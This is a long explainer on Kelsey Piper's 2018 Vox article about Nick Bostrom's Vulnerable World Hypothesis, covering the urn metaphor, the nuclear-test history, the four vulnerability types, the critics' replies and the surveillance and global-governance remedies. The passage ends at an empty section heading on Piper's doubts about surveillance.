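# Kelsey Piper's explainer on Nick Bostrom's Vulnerable World Hypothesis

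## What did Kelsey Piper's article explain?

On 19 November 2018, the American news site Vox published Kelsey Piper's *How technological progress is making it likelier than ever that humans will destroy ourselves*. Piper explained to general readers the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that some future invention might by default devastate the civilization that makes it, and that preventing this could take policing and world governance on a scale nobody has yet tried.

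Piper, born around 1992, founded a student group at Stanford for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. In 2018 she began writing for Future Perfect, the Vox column that covers public issues from that movement's perspective. She now writes for *The Argument*, an online magazine of liberal commentary that started in 2025. Bostrom was a professor at Oxford from 2008 to 2024. He directed the university's Future of Humanity Institute from its founding in 2005 until it closed in April 2024. He is best known for *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about the future of AI.

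### From working paper to journal

Bostrom posted the paper on his website in 2018 and went through several drafts. A Chinese translation by Xiaohu Zhu, Bostrom's *弱势世界假设* (2018), carries the version number 3.15. The paper was long enough to put off even interested readers, which left room for a journalist to explain it. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis by Bostrom*, a forum notice of the draft's release, the poster first doubts there will be time to read it all, then copies out the headings, a few definitions and the conclusion, which seemed more readable than the abstract.

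The economist Robin Hanson replied to Bostrom's draft before Piper's article appeared, and she drew on his criticism. The reading list on the *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* page of the discussion forum LessWrong dates his post to 16 November 2018, three days before her article. The same list includes works by Bertrand Russell from 1945 and Carl Sagan from 1994, so worry about self-destructive technology was not new. Bostrom contributed a set of definitions and a classification. The journal *Global Policy* published his final text online in September 2019 and in print that November, a year after Piper explained the draft.

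Judging by the surviving traces of the draft, the revision did not make Piper's account of the hypothesis itself outdated. The definition that the forum notice copied begins word for word as the journal's does, and the opening headings match. The published text still puts Hiroshima 73 years in the past, which was right in 2018 but a year out of date by the time it reached print.

For a reader of Piper, the most important change from the 2018 draft is a new box of policy implications on the first page. In it, Bostrom states that a general capacity to cope with inventions that let individuals kill on a huge scale would require "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance", in some scenarios before the invention arrives. He also lists milder measures against particular dangers, such as background checks in some biology laboratories. Piper, working from the draft, already discussed surveillance,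 so the box doesn't make her account wrong, but it makes the most contentious conclusion and some of the more modest alternatives more prominent.

### The urn of inventions

Both the paper and the article rely on a metaphor in which research is like drawing balls from a giant urn. Each ball is a possible idea, discovery or invention. Most of those drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial. Others have been some shade of gray, meaning moderately harmful or a mixture of good and bad. A black ball would be a technology that "invariably or by default destroys the civilization that invents it". Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck, not to humanity being especially careful or wise.

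Bostrom isn't gloomy about the draws so far. The human population has grown roughly a thousandfold in ten thousand years, and income per head, living standards and life expectancy have risen in the last two centuries. He worries because we "can invent but we cannot un-invent," so nobody could put a black ball back once it came out.

The definition covers only a technology that destroys the civilization "that invents it". European ships and weapons ruined indigenous societies in the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, and superior technology probably helped *Homo sapiens* displace the Neanderthals. Bostrom allows that the European inventions could count as a black-ball event for the indigenous societies, but those societies had not invented them. He cannot find a civilization that was destroyed by its own technology, so there is no direct historical example of what worries him.

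The urn metaphor is slightly misleading. In its simple version, the colour of each ball is a complete surprise, so a society can only keep drawing or stop. Bostrom thinks continued research would eventually reach a black ball, but he doesn't think ruin must follow, although the simple version implies that it would if the drawing never stopped. Later in the paper he refines the metaphor. The balls may have textures that give some clue to their colour, and elastic bands may join some of them, so that drawing one pulls out others. The urn is tubular, because some inventions have to come before others (no society flies jets while still chopping with flint axes). Instead of one careful hand, he imagines a crowd of prospectors competing for gold, glory and citations.

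With those repairs to the metaphor, it makes sense to ask which balls to reach for first. Piper also mentions the policy based on this idea, differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones.

### The hypothesis and its terms

In its simplest form, the Vulnerable World Hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. Bostrom's more careful version is that, if technological development continues, people will at some point attain "a set of capabilities" that make "the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless civilization has by then "sufficiently" left what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition.

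"Technology" here covers far more than machines. Scientific ideas, institutional designs, ideologies and memes all count, so a black ball need not be a device at all. The semi-anarchic default condition is more or less the world as it stands, and it has three features:

1. States have a limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot watch people and step in reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or a small group to commit an illegal act, even one that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
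2. Global governance is limited too. Countries have no dependable way to solve their shared problems or protect what they hold in common, particularly when vital national security interests are involved.
3. People and states have the usual wide range of human motives. Many of them want money, power, status or comfort. A few, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would bring civilization down even at great cost to themselves.

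Even a country with honest courts, a good police force and many treaties is "semi-anarchic" in Bostrom's sense, because some murders still succeed there and some treaties fail. According to Bostrom, ending this condition would take unprecedented policing or global governance.

The wording of the hypothesis also implies four ways to avoid disaster. A society could restrict technological development, so that the "if" condition is not met, or it could change any of the three features. Bostrom considers all four but emphasizes policing and governance. He says explicitly that the hypothesis could be true without civilization being doomed, because civilization could change in time.

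### How bad is "devastation"?

Bostrom's threshold for "civilizational devastation" is lower than the phrase suggests. The term covers any destructive event at least as bad as killing 15 per cent of the world's people, or cutting global GDP by more than half for longer than a decade. In 2018, when some 7.6 billion people were alive, 15 per cent meant about 1.1 billion deaths. That would be a horror with few if any parallels, but it would have left around 6.5 billion survivors, roughly the population of the world in 2005.

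Bostrom deliberately set a low bar for how much destruction the hypothesis requires. He mentions a stricter version, about human extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's future. But he mainly wants to know whether staying in the default condition would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to leaving it, and he thinks it could be even without extinction. He supposes that even people who deeply distrust government surveillance would accept much more of it if nothing else could prevent "occasional region-wide destruction".

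If less severe catastrophes count, the hypothesis is more likely to be true. But the case for extreme remedies is also weaker, because a person might accept constant monitoring to save the species but not to avert a terrible decade.

The headline on Piper's article overstates this threshold. "Humans will destroy ourselves" sounds like the end of the species, but an event that most people survive could satisfy Bostrom's definition. The headline better fits his looser wording elsewhere in the paper. He defines a black ball as something that "destroys" a civilization, and he writes in his informal statement of the hypothesis that civilization almost certainly gets "destroyed". He uses the weaker term, devastation, only in the precise version, and gives the 15 per cent figure a page later.

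The other half of the headline, "likelier than ever," departs further from the hypothesis. It means that the danger has been rising and is now at its peak. The hypothesis is about what would happen at some unspecified level of technology, so it could be true even if the danger were lower this year than last. Hanson drew much the same distinction in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018). He pointed out that Bostrom does not say our world is in fact vulnerable, but that the paper came out when many people in the technology business were saying something close to it. They warned that small groups could do ever more damage with guns, germs, planes, computer hacking and so on. The Vox headline, whoever wrote it, is closer to those warnings than to Bostrom's paper.

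### An open question

Bostrom says that arguing for the hypothesis is not a primary purpose of his paper. He regards its truth as "an open question", though it would seem unreasonable to him, on the available evidence, to be "at all confident" that it is false.

Bostrom's position rules out being sure that the urn contains no black ball, but it doesn't require being sure that it contains one. Someone who gives the hypothesis a one-in-three chance of being true could agree with him, and so could someone who thinks it more likely than not. He gives no probability of his own. The hypothesis would also be hard to settle by waiting, because the phrase "at some point" sets no date. Another century without a black ball would not refute it, though it might reasonably make people less worried. Bostrom claims to offer a set of concepts for thinking about humanity's situation, and he says they need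 to be combined with other considerations before they yield any definite policy.

The abstract in Stafforini's online catalogue, which is marked as AI-generated, suggests that some of this caution reached Vox's readers. According to the abstract, the article explores "the possibility" of a vulnerable world, and humanity's escape so far "may be due to luck". This wording suits an open question and is more careful than the headline. But an automatic summary is weak evidence of the article's tone, and this one wrongly credits the article to Bostrom, so it can't always separate his claims from Piper's. It is better evidence of the order of topics.

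### How Piper arranged the article

According to the abstract, Piper began by saying that technological progress brings benefits but also makes destruction on a massive scale easier. This opening helps readers who might otherwise take the subject for an attack on science, and it is faithful to Bostrom, who compares inventions to balls drawn from an urn and treats most of them as beneficial. She then discussed luck and nuclear weapons, suggesting that the world escaped disaster in early nuclear tests partly by chance. Next she considered destructive technologies that are simple and cheap to produce. Even if any one person is very unlikely to use such a technology, she reasoned, a large enough population will contain someone who does. She went on to possible solutions, including a halt to technological progress and a global surveillance state. The abstract ends with a call to take the risks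 seriously.

Bostrom uses a different order. He starts with the urn, tells an imaginary history in which nuclear bombs are easy to make, and only then defines his hypothesis. He next describes four types of vulnerability, and he discusses the real nuclear tests under the last type, which concerns accidents. If the abstract has the sequence right, Piper put the tests before the easily made bombs. That order suits a newspaper-style piece because the tests actually happened.

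Piper's article left out a good deal of Bostrom's paper. The journal version runs to 22 pages with more than forty notes, and much of it consists of distinctions that few general readers would miss. The article kept the urn metaphor, the easily made bomb and the argument from large numbers of people. Its abstract doesn't mention the 15 per cent threshold, the three-part default condition, the stricter version about extinction, or the cases in which the danger comes from governments with reasons to strike first or from millions of ordinary people each doing a little harm. The full article may cover some of these, since the abstract also omits global governance, which Piper certainly discussed. Still, the emphasis falls on the lone attacker with a cheap weapon, which is only one part of the paper, though the most vivid.

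Piper also included some objections of the kind Bostrom had deliberately left out, giving her own doubts about surveillance and Hanson's about a more unified world government. Bostrom writes that he will say little about the difficulties of stronger policing and global governance and "almost nothing" about their potential downsides, partly because they are already well known. He warns readers not to take this as a sign that the objections are weak. Leaving them out is reasonable in a technical paper whose readers can supply the objections themselves, but a newspaper reader new to the idea of universal surveillance may not be able to.

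## How does the "black ball" argument work?

The part of Bostrom's argument that Piper relays rests on three claims, which she changed little, judging by her article's abstract. Humanity has survived its dangerous inventions partly by luck, some future invention could make mass destruction cheap, and somebody would then use it. Cheap destruction and a willing user would be enough for a disaster. The claim about luck matters because it undercuts the reassuring thought that nothing will go terribly wrong because nothing has so far.

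### Luck and the burning atmosphere

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller realized that a nuclear explosion would create temperatures never before seen on Earth, which could conceivably start a fusion reaction that spread through the air or the sea. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) reports that Teller raised this fear at a meeting in Berkeley. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the head of the Los Alamos laboratory, told his superior and ordered calculations. In Bostrom's account, these indicated that the atmosphere would not ignite, and the first nuclear explosion, the Trinity test of July 1945, confirmed this.

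Jason Matheny, as director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gave a different account. He said that the calculations showing ignition to be impossible came only after Trinity, and that by one account Enrico Fermi had put the chance as high as 10 per cent. Matheny's version is probably too harsh. A physicist quoted in the essay *Security Mindset in the Manhattan Project* recalled that Teller gave the problem to Emil Konopinski, whose work resolved it. The physicist said that Fermi never believed in the danger and offered a bet on it at Trinity to relieve the tension. The 10 per cent estimate could easily have come from retellings of that joke.

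The dates may explain the rest of the disagreement. Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote the best-known report on the question, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, in 1946, a year after the test. They concluded that hot air would radiate energy away faster than fusion could supply it, even if nitrogen reacted far more readily than anyone expected. But the ratio of losses to gains, their "safety factor", fell to about 1.6 at temperatures well beyond what the bombs of the day could reach. They recommended further work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. Piper returned to the episode in *The true story behind Oppenheimer's atomic test* (2023), when the film *Oppenheimer* was released. The article's subheading describes the chance of ignition as "unlikely", in quotation marks, and adds that this chance didn't stop the project.

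The physicists got a different calculation badly wrong. On 1 March 1954 (*A Fireball in the Marshall Islands*, Los Angeles Review of Books), the United States detonated a thermonuclear bomb at Bikini Atoll in a test called Castle Bravo. The bomb's designers predicted a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. The actual yield was 15, nearly double the top of the range. The designers had assumed that only one of the bomb's two lithium isotopes, lithium-6, would contribute, but the other, lithium-7, turned into tritium, a fusion fuel, much faster than they expected (Michael Nielsen, *Which Future?*, 2026). Fallout poisoned people on islands downwind and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

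Bostrom thinks it was lucky that the mistake was in the Castle Bravo calculation and not in the one about the atmosphere. The Castle Bravo error, a factor of 2.5, can't fairly be compared with the smaller safety factor of 1.6 in the 1946 report on the atmosphere. The 1946 calculation used deliberate worst-case assumptions about nitrogen, and the factor of 1.6 applied to temperatures that nobody could produce. The Castle Bravo team was making a best guess and had left out a reaction. Castle Bravo shows that excellent physicists could overlook something important and then state a range too narrow to cover the mistake. That is a good reason to doubt anyone's confidence before Trinity, but it isn't evidence that the atmosphere nearly caught fire.

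"Luck" is also an odd word for the air not catching fire in 1945, because physics made such a fire impossible. The gamble was relying on a calculation when nobody knew how likely it was to contain a mistake. The Cold War is better evidence of luck in the ordinary sense, because it might have gone differently. Nielsen credits two Soviet officers, Vasili Arkhipov and Stanislav Petrov, with each stopping a full-scale nuclear exchange. Bostrom is more guarded and says that how close the world came is still in dispute.

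### A bomb made of glass, metal and a battery

Real atomic bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are very hard to make. In Bostrom's "easy nukes" thought experiment, neither is needed. Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, instead finds that anyone can set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Bostrom uses the scenario to ask what Szilard, or a government, could do about it.

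He could try to keep it secret. But other physicists will have the same idea sooner or later, and few will agree to keep quiet unless he explains why, which would spread the secret. Meanwhile physics advances, until any inventive student could work it out.

Suppose he gets through to President Roosevelt, who bans nuclear physics outside secure government laboratories. The government can't tell the public why, which makes the ban hard to defend in Congress or the courts. It has to close university physics departments, and the people it forces out wonder what the danger was. Some of them guess, and a few reveal the answer to show off. A disgruntled employee leaks the secret, or a spy sells it. Even a perfect American ban wouldn't stop scientists in other countries.

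The remaining option is to control the materials, but nobody can abolish metal. A government could ban glass, but old panes and broken pieces would remain for decades, and some people would hide batteries before the police could seize them. Bostrom thinks the political will for such measures would probably appear only after several cities had been destroyed. In his optimistic version, people abandon the cities, give up glass and electricity, and live under constant surveillance, with penalties for possession that might include execution on the spot. In the pessimistic one, they fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build another bomb.

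The story shows that the usual controls depend on a bottleneck. For nuclear weapons, the bottleneck is fissile material, which is a large part of why only nine states have them. The story doesn't show that an invention without a bottleneck is likely, and Bostrom doesn't claim that it does.

To make the possibility less abstract, Nielsen calculates in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) that the energy in a one-kiloton explosion would cost only about $50,000 if bought as electricity at 5 cents a kilowatt-hour, so energy isn't what makes nuclear weapons expensive. An American B83 bomb, which yields up to 1.2 megatons, costs even less per kiloton, roughly $8,000 in 2023 dollars.

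Nielsen also imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands of magnesium grains, each with a thin coat of oxide. Carbon dioxide smothers ordinary fires, so the inhabitants might never have seen one. But magnesium burns hot enough to pull oxygen out of carbon dioxide. Once the inhabitants knew enough chemistry to make a little oxygen and a strong spark, one of them could set the whole landscape alight. Nielsen admits he has made only basic checks of the chemistry. If the chemistry is right, the planet is a vulnerable world under our own laws of physics, and its inhabitants would have no reason to suspect it.

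Nielsen thinks we can rule out some dangers this simple because they would already have wrecked the Earth by accident, but that this reasoning doesn't work for weapons. Natural processes combine substances more or less at random, and even in billions of years they have produced only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations. A person who understands the chemistry can go straight to the dangerous ones.

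### One person in a million

Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the "apocalyptic residual," the people who would destroy civilization no matter what happened to them. In a world of eight billion, that would be more than 8,000 people.

But some of the 8,000 willing people will never get hold of the technology, and others will bungle the attack. The expected number of successful attacks is the population multiplied by the share who are willing, the share of willing people who have access, and the share of attempts that succeed. If the attackers act independently, the chance of at least one success is 1 − e⁻ⁿ, where n is the expected number. The figures below are illustrations, not estimates.

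| Willing | With access | Attempts that succeed | Expected successes | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | everyone | all | 8,000 | practically certain |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | 8 | over 99.9% |
| 1 in a billion | everyone | all | 8 | over 99.9% |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 | 0.08 | about 8% |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 | 0.008 | about 0.8% |

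Each row is a simple multiplication, so a tenfold cut in any of the shares has the same benefit, but some shares can plausibly change more than others. The danger in "easy nukes" comes mostly from the assumption that everyone has access. If only 80,000 specialists could use the technology, as in the last row, the same one in a million would be much less frightening. That proportion may also be different among specialists, because employers can screen them, but a determined group can send its members to get the training. And if the 0.08 in that row were the expected number *each year*, the chance of at least one success would pass 50 per cent within nine years.

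The number of successful attacks needed for a catastrophe depends on the weapon. If each attack killed a million people, about 1,200 would kill 15 per cent of humanity, Bostrom's threshold for devastation. With universal access and 8,000 willing attackers, about one attempt in seven would have to succeed. A weapon that could kill billions would need to succeed only once, so even the 8 per cent row would be alarming. This is why Bostrom counts both very easy ways of doing moderate harm and moderately easy ways of doing extreme harm.

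The one-in-a-million figure is a guess. Bostrom has evidence that the number isn't zero, since the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and Al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons. He also argues that the exact number matters less than it seems to. For all anyone knows, a technology that lets an average person kill at least a million people might about as easily let them kill ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. The number of attackers needed for devastation could therefore be almost anywhere across a range of roughly four powers of ten. Halving the apocalyptic residual would help only if the number needed fell between the old total and the new one, and a factor of two covers about 7 or 8 per cent of that range. Bostrom puts the reduction in risk at 5 or 10 per cent. By the same reasoning, an error of a factor of two in his guess wouldn't make much difference, but an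 error of a factor of a thousand would.

### Four kinds of vulnerability

Lone attackers are only one of the dangers in Bostrom's paper. He sorts the ways a technology could devastate civilization into four types:

- **Type-1:** destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. "Easy nukes" is the example.
- **Type-2a:** a few powerful actors can devastate civilization and have incentives to do it. In "safe first strike", new technology makes missile submarines easy to track and launches hard to detect, so that whichever superpower attacks first survives more or less unharmed.
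- **Type-2b:** a great many people have incentives to do something slightly harmful, and the harm adds up to devastation. In "worse global warming", the same emissions heat the planet by 15 or 20 °C instead of about 3 °C.
- **Type-0:** a technology carries a hidden risk, and its inventors cause the devastation by accident. In "surprising strangelets", a physics experiment starts converting ordinary matter into strange matter and destroys the planet. Physicists consider this extraordinarily unlikely, but their analysis could contain a mistake, as the one for Castle Bravo did.

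The one-in-a-million reasoning applies only to Type-1. If only one government in a million would launch a first strike, the nine nuclear states would pose little danger. Type-2a is dangerous because normal leaders might strike first out of fear that the other side was about to strike. Type-2b requires even less malice, as Bostrom suspects that saving less than 1 per cent of annual income would be enough to tempt half the world's people into a harmful action.

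Atmospheric ignition is harder to classify. Suppose physicists in 1945 had found a 1 per cent chance of burning the atmosphere, and needed ten more years of study to be sure. They might have gone ahead anyway for fear that Hitler would get the bomb first. Bostrom would call this Type-2a, because rivalry would have pushed them to risk a disaster nobody wanted. It would be Type-0 only if the people in charge had been willing to proceed even without a rival, because they misjudged the danger.

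Piper's article covers Type-1 and the nuclear tests that Bostrom uses to introduce Type-0. Its abstract suggests that it leaves out the other two types. If so, readers could easily have concluded that the problem was a few murderous people, although half of Bostrom's types require only ordinary motives.

### Does a black ball have to come?

If every draw from the urn has the same small chance of being black, a long enough run of draws is almost sure to include a black ball. If that chance is one in a thousand, humanity has about a 37 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 draws and less than a 1 per cent chance of surviving 5,000. The Next Web (2019) summarized Bostrom's argument similarly, saying that if there is a black ball, someone will pull it out one day.

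Bostrom's amendments to the metaphor weaken this argument, because people with clues to a ball's colour can avoid some of the bad ones, and a defence might be drawn before the danger it protects against. He also says that vulnerabilities can close again when protection becomes affordable. A commenter on a forum post about Bostrom's paper went further, suggesting that drawing some white balls lightens the dark ones still in the urn, in the way that a century of medical progress has made pandemics less dangerous. But Bostrom also describes a crowd of prospectors drawing the balls, which strengthens the argument because a crowd probably won't leave a suspicious ball alone, even though one careful person could.

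Nielsen has a more basic objection to the idea that people must eventually draw a black ball. The number of possible technologies grows exponentially as designs become more complex, so people will only ever invent a tiny fraction of them. The urn could therefore contain a black ball that nobody ever draws. In that case, Bostrom's informal hypothesis, that there is at least one black ball, would be true, but his precise one, that people will at some point attain the dangerous capabilities, could be false. This is only partly comforting, because people don't search at random and some are trying to invent weapons.

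In his 2023 notes, Nielsen calls simple, cheap and immensely destructive technologies "recipes for ruin". He now thinks their existence depends partly on circumstances, though he once thought it depended only on the laws of physics and a civilization's level of technology. For example, whether a virus causes a pandemic depends on people's immunity, and fire is much less dangerous where there are fire-resistant materials and a fire brigade. So whether a ball is black depends on the society and the time.

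He proposes a rough opposite to Bostrom's view, the Friendly World Hypothesis, which holds that ruinous capabilities are extremely unlikely to appear even if the world stays semi-anarchic. He thinks most people assume this without arguing for it, as he did for most of his life. Neither view can be tested in the usual way, since both are about all future technologies, and people's opinions depend a good deal on whether their training has taught them to expect surprises from nature. By 2026 he had stopped asking whether the hypothesis was true or false. He prefers to ask *how* vulnerable the world is, partly because the answer can change with its technology and institutions.

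### Could antidotes arrive in time?

In *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, Maxwell Tabarrok (2022) accepts that there may be black balls but draws almost the opposite lesson. He argues that dangerous technologies usually have several possible antidotes. Cheap vaccines, better protective equipment or stronger immune systems could each defeat an engineered disease. People might survive even easy nukes if they had blast-resistant buildings or lived much further apart.

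Tabarrok's simplest case is an urn with two balls, one black and one its antidote. If they are drawn one at a time, the black ball has an even chance of coming out first, but drawing both together avoids any unprotected period. More generally, he thinks that more people inventing things at once, and faster, would improve the odds of having each antidote in time. If the antidote does come second, faster progress shortens the wait.

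Tabarrok's argument depends on every black ball having an antidote. He thinks this is almost certain, because he puts the ratio of black balls to white at no more than about one in 500 million. But having far more useful inventions than dangerous ones doesn't help unless one of them counters the particular danger. He also assumes that a civilization with every possible technology would be safe, which is a large part of what Bostrom's hypothesis puts in doubt. When a commenter challenged this assumption, Tabarrok conceded that he couldn't prove it.

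Another commenter replied that Tabarrok had missed the definition. A black ball devastates civilization *by default*, so a disease that masks or vaccines would stop in time is not a black ball. This is correct, but it leaves open whether any such technology exists, and Tabarrok's point is that there may be fewer than Bostrom's readers suppose.

The more damaging reply is that an antidote must be deployed as well as discovered. An attacker may need to use a weapon only once, in one place, while a defence may have to work everywhere and all the time. Tabarrok answers that an antidote has to be cheap enough to counter the threat, as perhaps a vaccine at $1 a dose or a mask at 50 cents would be against a virus that costs $5 per infection. By that definition, drawing both balls together is safe, but only because he has defined "antidote" to include success, much as Bostrom defined "black ball"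 to include failure.

Faster invention may not help much, because protection depends on how fast people can put a defence in place. A laboratory might design a vaccine in days, but somebody still has to make billions of doses and persuade people to take them. Nielsen points out that how fast societies respond to new threats often depends on their institutions rather than their technology. His example of a defence that works is fire safety, on which the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year by 2014. People had thousands of years to develop it, during which no single fire could have destroyed the world.

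## Would mass surveillance and stronger global governance make the world safer?

If a defence may come too late, people have to avoid the dangerous invention or stop anyone from using it. Bostrom sees only limited promise in two of his four responses, restricting technology and changing people's motives. He hopes the other two, preventive policing and global governance, can provide general protection, and these are the two that Piper criticized.

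### Slowing some inventions

Bostrom rejects a general halt to technology. He counts ideas and institutions as technology, so a halt would mean ending nearly all inventive activity everywhere. He doubts anyone could achieve that, and he would regard the resulting permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe in itself.

Bostrom favours slowing particular lines of research while speeding up protective ones, a policy called differential technological development. Laser isotope separation, for example, could let people enrich uranium with less energy and in a smaller plant. Bostrom would discourage this research because slightly cheaper nuclear power would hardly make up for making bombs easier to build. He would speed up work on monitoring disease outbreaks and detecting secret weapons programmes.

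Scientists often reply that somebody else will do the work anyway. Bostrom answers that the order of inventions matters even if all of them are inevitable, because a defence should ideally come before the weapon. He adds that a scientist whose work made no difference to the date of a discovery would be wasting time and money, and should stop for that reason. Even a short delay can help. If a weapon carried a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe each month until a defence was ready, delaying the weapon by a month without delaying the defence would remove about one percentage point of risk. But delay doesn't solve the problem if attack permanently keeps its advantage over defence.

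The policy also requires some idea of which inventions are dangerous before anyone makes them. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković proposes a map of which possible technologies lead to which, like the "tech tree" in a strategy game. He thinks Bostrom gives up on relinquishment too easily, like a driver who decides a broken-down car can't be fixed because it has tens of thousands of parts. A good mechanic doesn't know every part, but knows what each group of parts does and which ones tend to fail.

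The comparison is a little unfair, since Bostrom dismisses only a general halt, and picking out the faulty parts is roughly what differential development means. It also makes the job sound easier than it is, because mechanics have seen thousands of cars break down, while nobody has seen a civilization destroyed by its own technology. Identifying the black balls would also help anyone who wanted one, and Bostrom mentions in a note that risk assessment can increase risk by producing dangerous information.

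### Changing what people want

Bostrom's estimate that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent follows from a simple formula. A factor of two covers log₁₀ 2, or about 0.30, of one power of ten in the number of attackers needed. If the uncertainty extends over *d* powers of ten, halving the residual therefore removes a share of the risk equal to

0.30 / *d*

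This gives 10 per cent for three powers of ten and 5 per cent for six. Even a tenfold cut in the residual would remove only 1/*d* of the risk, which is between 17 and 33 per cent.

The estimate assumes that nearly everyone has access to the weapon. Changing motives works much better when few people have access and one success would be enough to cause disaster. In the earlier example with 0.08 expected successes, halving the number of willing people would cut the chance of disaster from about 8 per cent to 4. Bostrom accepts this for a technology's first years, while only specialists can use it and employers could screen them.

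Motives also matter more when the danger comes from governments. A "safe first strike" would worry people much less if the rival powers felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. Changing the attitudes of a few states is hard, but easier than reaching every potential mass murderer. For Type-2b, Bostrom imagines that people would do something destructive to save 1 per cent of their income. If they became twice as altruistic, they would do it only to save at least 2 per cent. That would avert disaster only if the actual saving fell between 1 and 2 per cent.

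### The High-tech Panopticon

The usual controls on weapons also have gaps. Secrecy fails when someone rediscovers the secret, and the threat of punishment fails against people who don't care what happens to them. Bostrom concludes that a general defence against Type-1 dangers would need police who could stop almost anyone preparing an attack. His illustration, the High-tech Panopticon, works like this:

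1. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. People may take it off only in places with enough sensors of their own, which include most buildings and vehicles.
2. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound. AI classifies the wearer's activities, hand movements and nearby objects as they happen.
3. If something looks suspicious, the system sends the feed to a "patriot monitoring station", where a "freedom officer" watches and listens.
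4. The officer can ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone.
5. If the wearer ignores repeated warnings, the police may make an arrest.

Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until an investigation needs them. Both AI and people watch the officers for abuse. In one variation, the authorities see an anonymous clip only if at least ten of the hundred randomly chosen citizens who watch it think it deserves a closer look. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names as a reminder of how else a government might use the system.

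A surveillance system would have to be extraordinarily reliable to protect against the worst weapons. Suppose 8,000 people each tried to release something that could kill billions, and each would succeed unless the police stepped in. Stopping 99.9 per cent of them would still let eight through. At 99.99 per cent, the chance of at least one success would be about 55 per cent, and at 99.999 per cent it would be about 8 per cent. If each person instead had a bomb that could kill a million people, stopping 90 per cent would leave 800 attacks and 800 million dead, which is appalling but below Bostrom's threshold for devastation. Partial surveillance could therefore save many lives from such bombs while giving almost no protection from weapons that could kill billions.

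False alarms are the other difficulty. Bostrom thinks that after "easy nukes" had destroyed a few great cities, the public would probably support jailing a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. With 8,000 plotters, that would mean 800,000 innocent prisoners. To keep to that ratio, a system that caught every plotter could wrongly accuse no more than one person in 10,000. A false alarm in the Panopticon would do less harm than imprisonment, because an officer can begin by asking a question. But the system would have far more chances to make mistakes, since it would be judging everyone all day.

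### Is $140 a year less than 1 per cent of world GDP?

Bostrom writes that if the surveillance system cost about $140 per person per year, covering the whole world would cost less than 1 per cent of world GDP. For the 2018 population of 7.6 billion, the total would be about $1.06 trillion a year. The claim is true only if world GDP per person is above $14,000.

| Measure of 2018 world GDP | Approximate total | Per head | $140 as a share |
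|---|---|---|---|
| Market exchange rates | $86 trillion | $11,300 | 1.2% |
| Purchasing power parity | $130 trillion | $17,100 | 0.8% |

So the claim was false at market rates when Bostrom wrote, but true at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries. Neither measure is exactly right, because a government would buy many cameras at world prices but pay its officers local wages. By 2025, growth and inflation had brought world GDP per head at market rates to around $14,000, so $140 was close to 1 per cent by that measure too.

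The difference matters less than whether $140 per person per year would be enough. Bostrom suggests the cost might fall to this figure but gives no breakdown. In a city of a million people, it would raise $140 million a year. Even if the city spent nothing on tags or computers, it could employ only 2,800 officers at $50,000 each. Perhaps 600 would be on duty at any moment, each responsible for more than 1,600 people, so AI would have to do nearly all the watching.

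Bostrom also suggests that the Panopticon would plausibly pay for itself, even without counting any catastrophes it prevented, because it would nearly eliminate many ordinary crimes and reduce spending on courts and prisons. Those savings depend on using it for everyday law enforcement, which weakens one of his replies to critics.

### Which dangers need agreement between states?

Surveillance is most useful against Type-1 dangers, where the attackers are individuals or small groups. Bostrom's other remedy, global governance, is for dangers that states create or refuse to control.

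| Vulnerability | What surveillance could do | What agreement between states could do |
|---|---|---|
| Type-1 | Stop attackers before they act | Make sure no country leaves its own attackers unwatched |
| Type-2a | Little directly, though it might help verify treaties | Ban the weapon and inspect for it |
| Type-2b | Often little, since polluters can be punished later | Stop countries from leaving the effort to others |
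| Type-0 | Little, since the inventors mean no harm | Little, since even well-coordinated inventors would go ahead |

There are exceptions. Bostrom imagines a "runaway mob" that kills anyone who refuses to join it. Police might need to act early to stop this Type-2b danger. Surveillance could also make Type-2a dangers worse. Modern states fought their bloodiest wars with the help of efficient taxation, conscription and propaganda, and a government with more control over its people might be better at fighting another such war.

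A world authority could guard against a "safe first strike" by ordering every state to dismantle its nuclear weapons and inspecting as intrusively as necessary, or by keeping an arsenal of its own in case somebody cheated. It would have to make every country watch its citizens to guard against a germ that one person could use to kill billions. Bostrom compares a country that refused, perhaps because its constitution protected privacy, to a failed state that shelters pirates, even if the country was otherwise well governed.

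Bostrom notes that a single dominant superpower could theoretically serve as this authority, if it could impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency. The hypothesis doesn't require a world parliament, or even a legitimate authority. Bostrom isn't endorsing rule by a superpower, but anyone weighing his argument has to consider it as one form the remedy could take.

### Piper's doubts about surveillance

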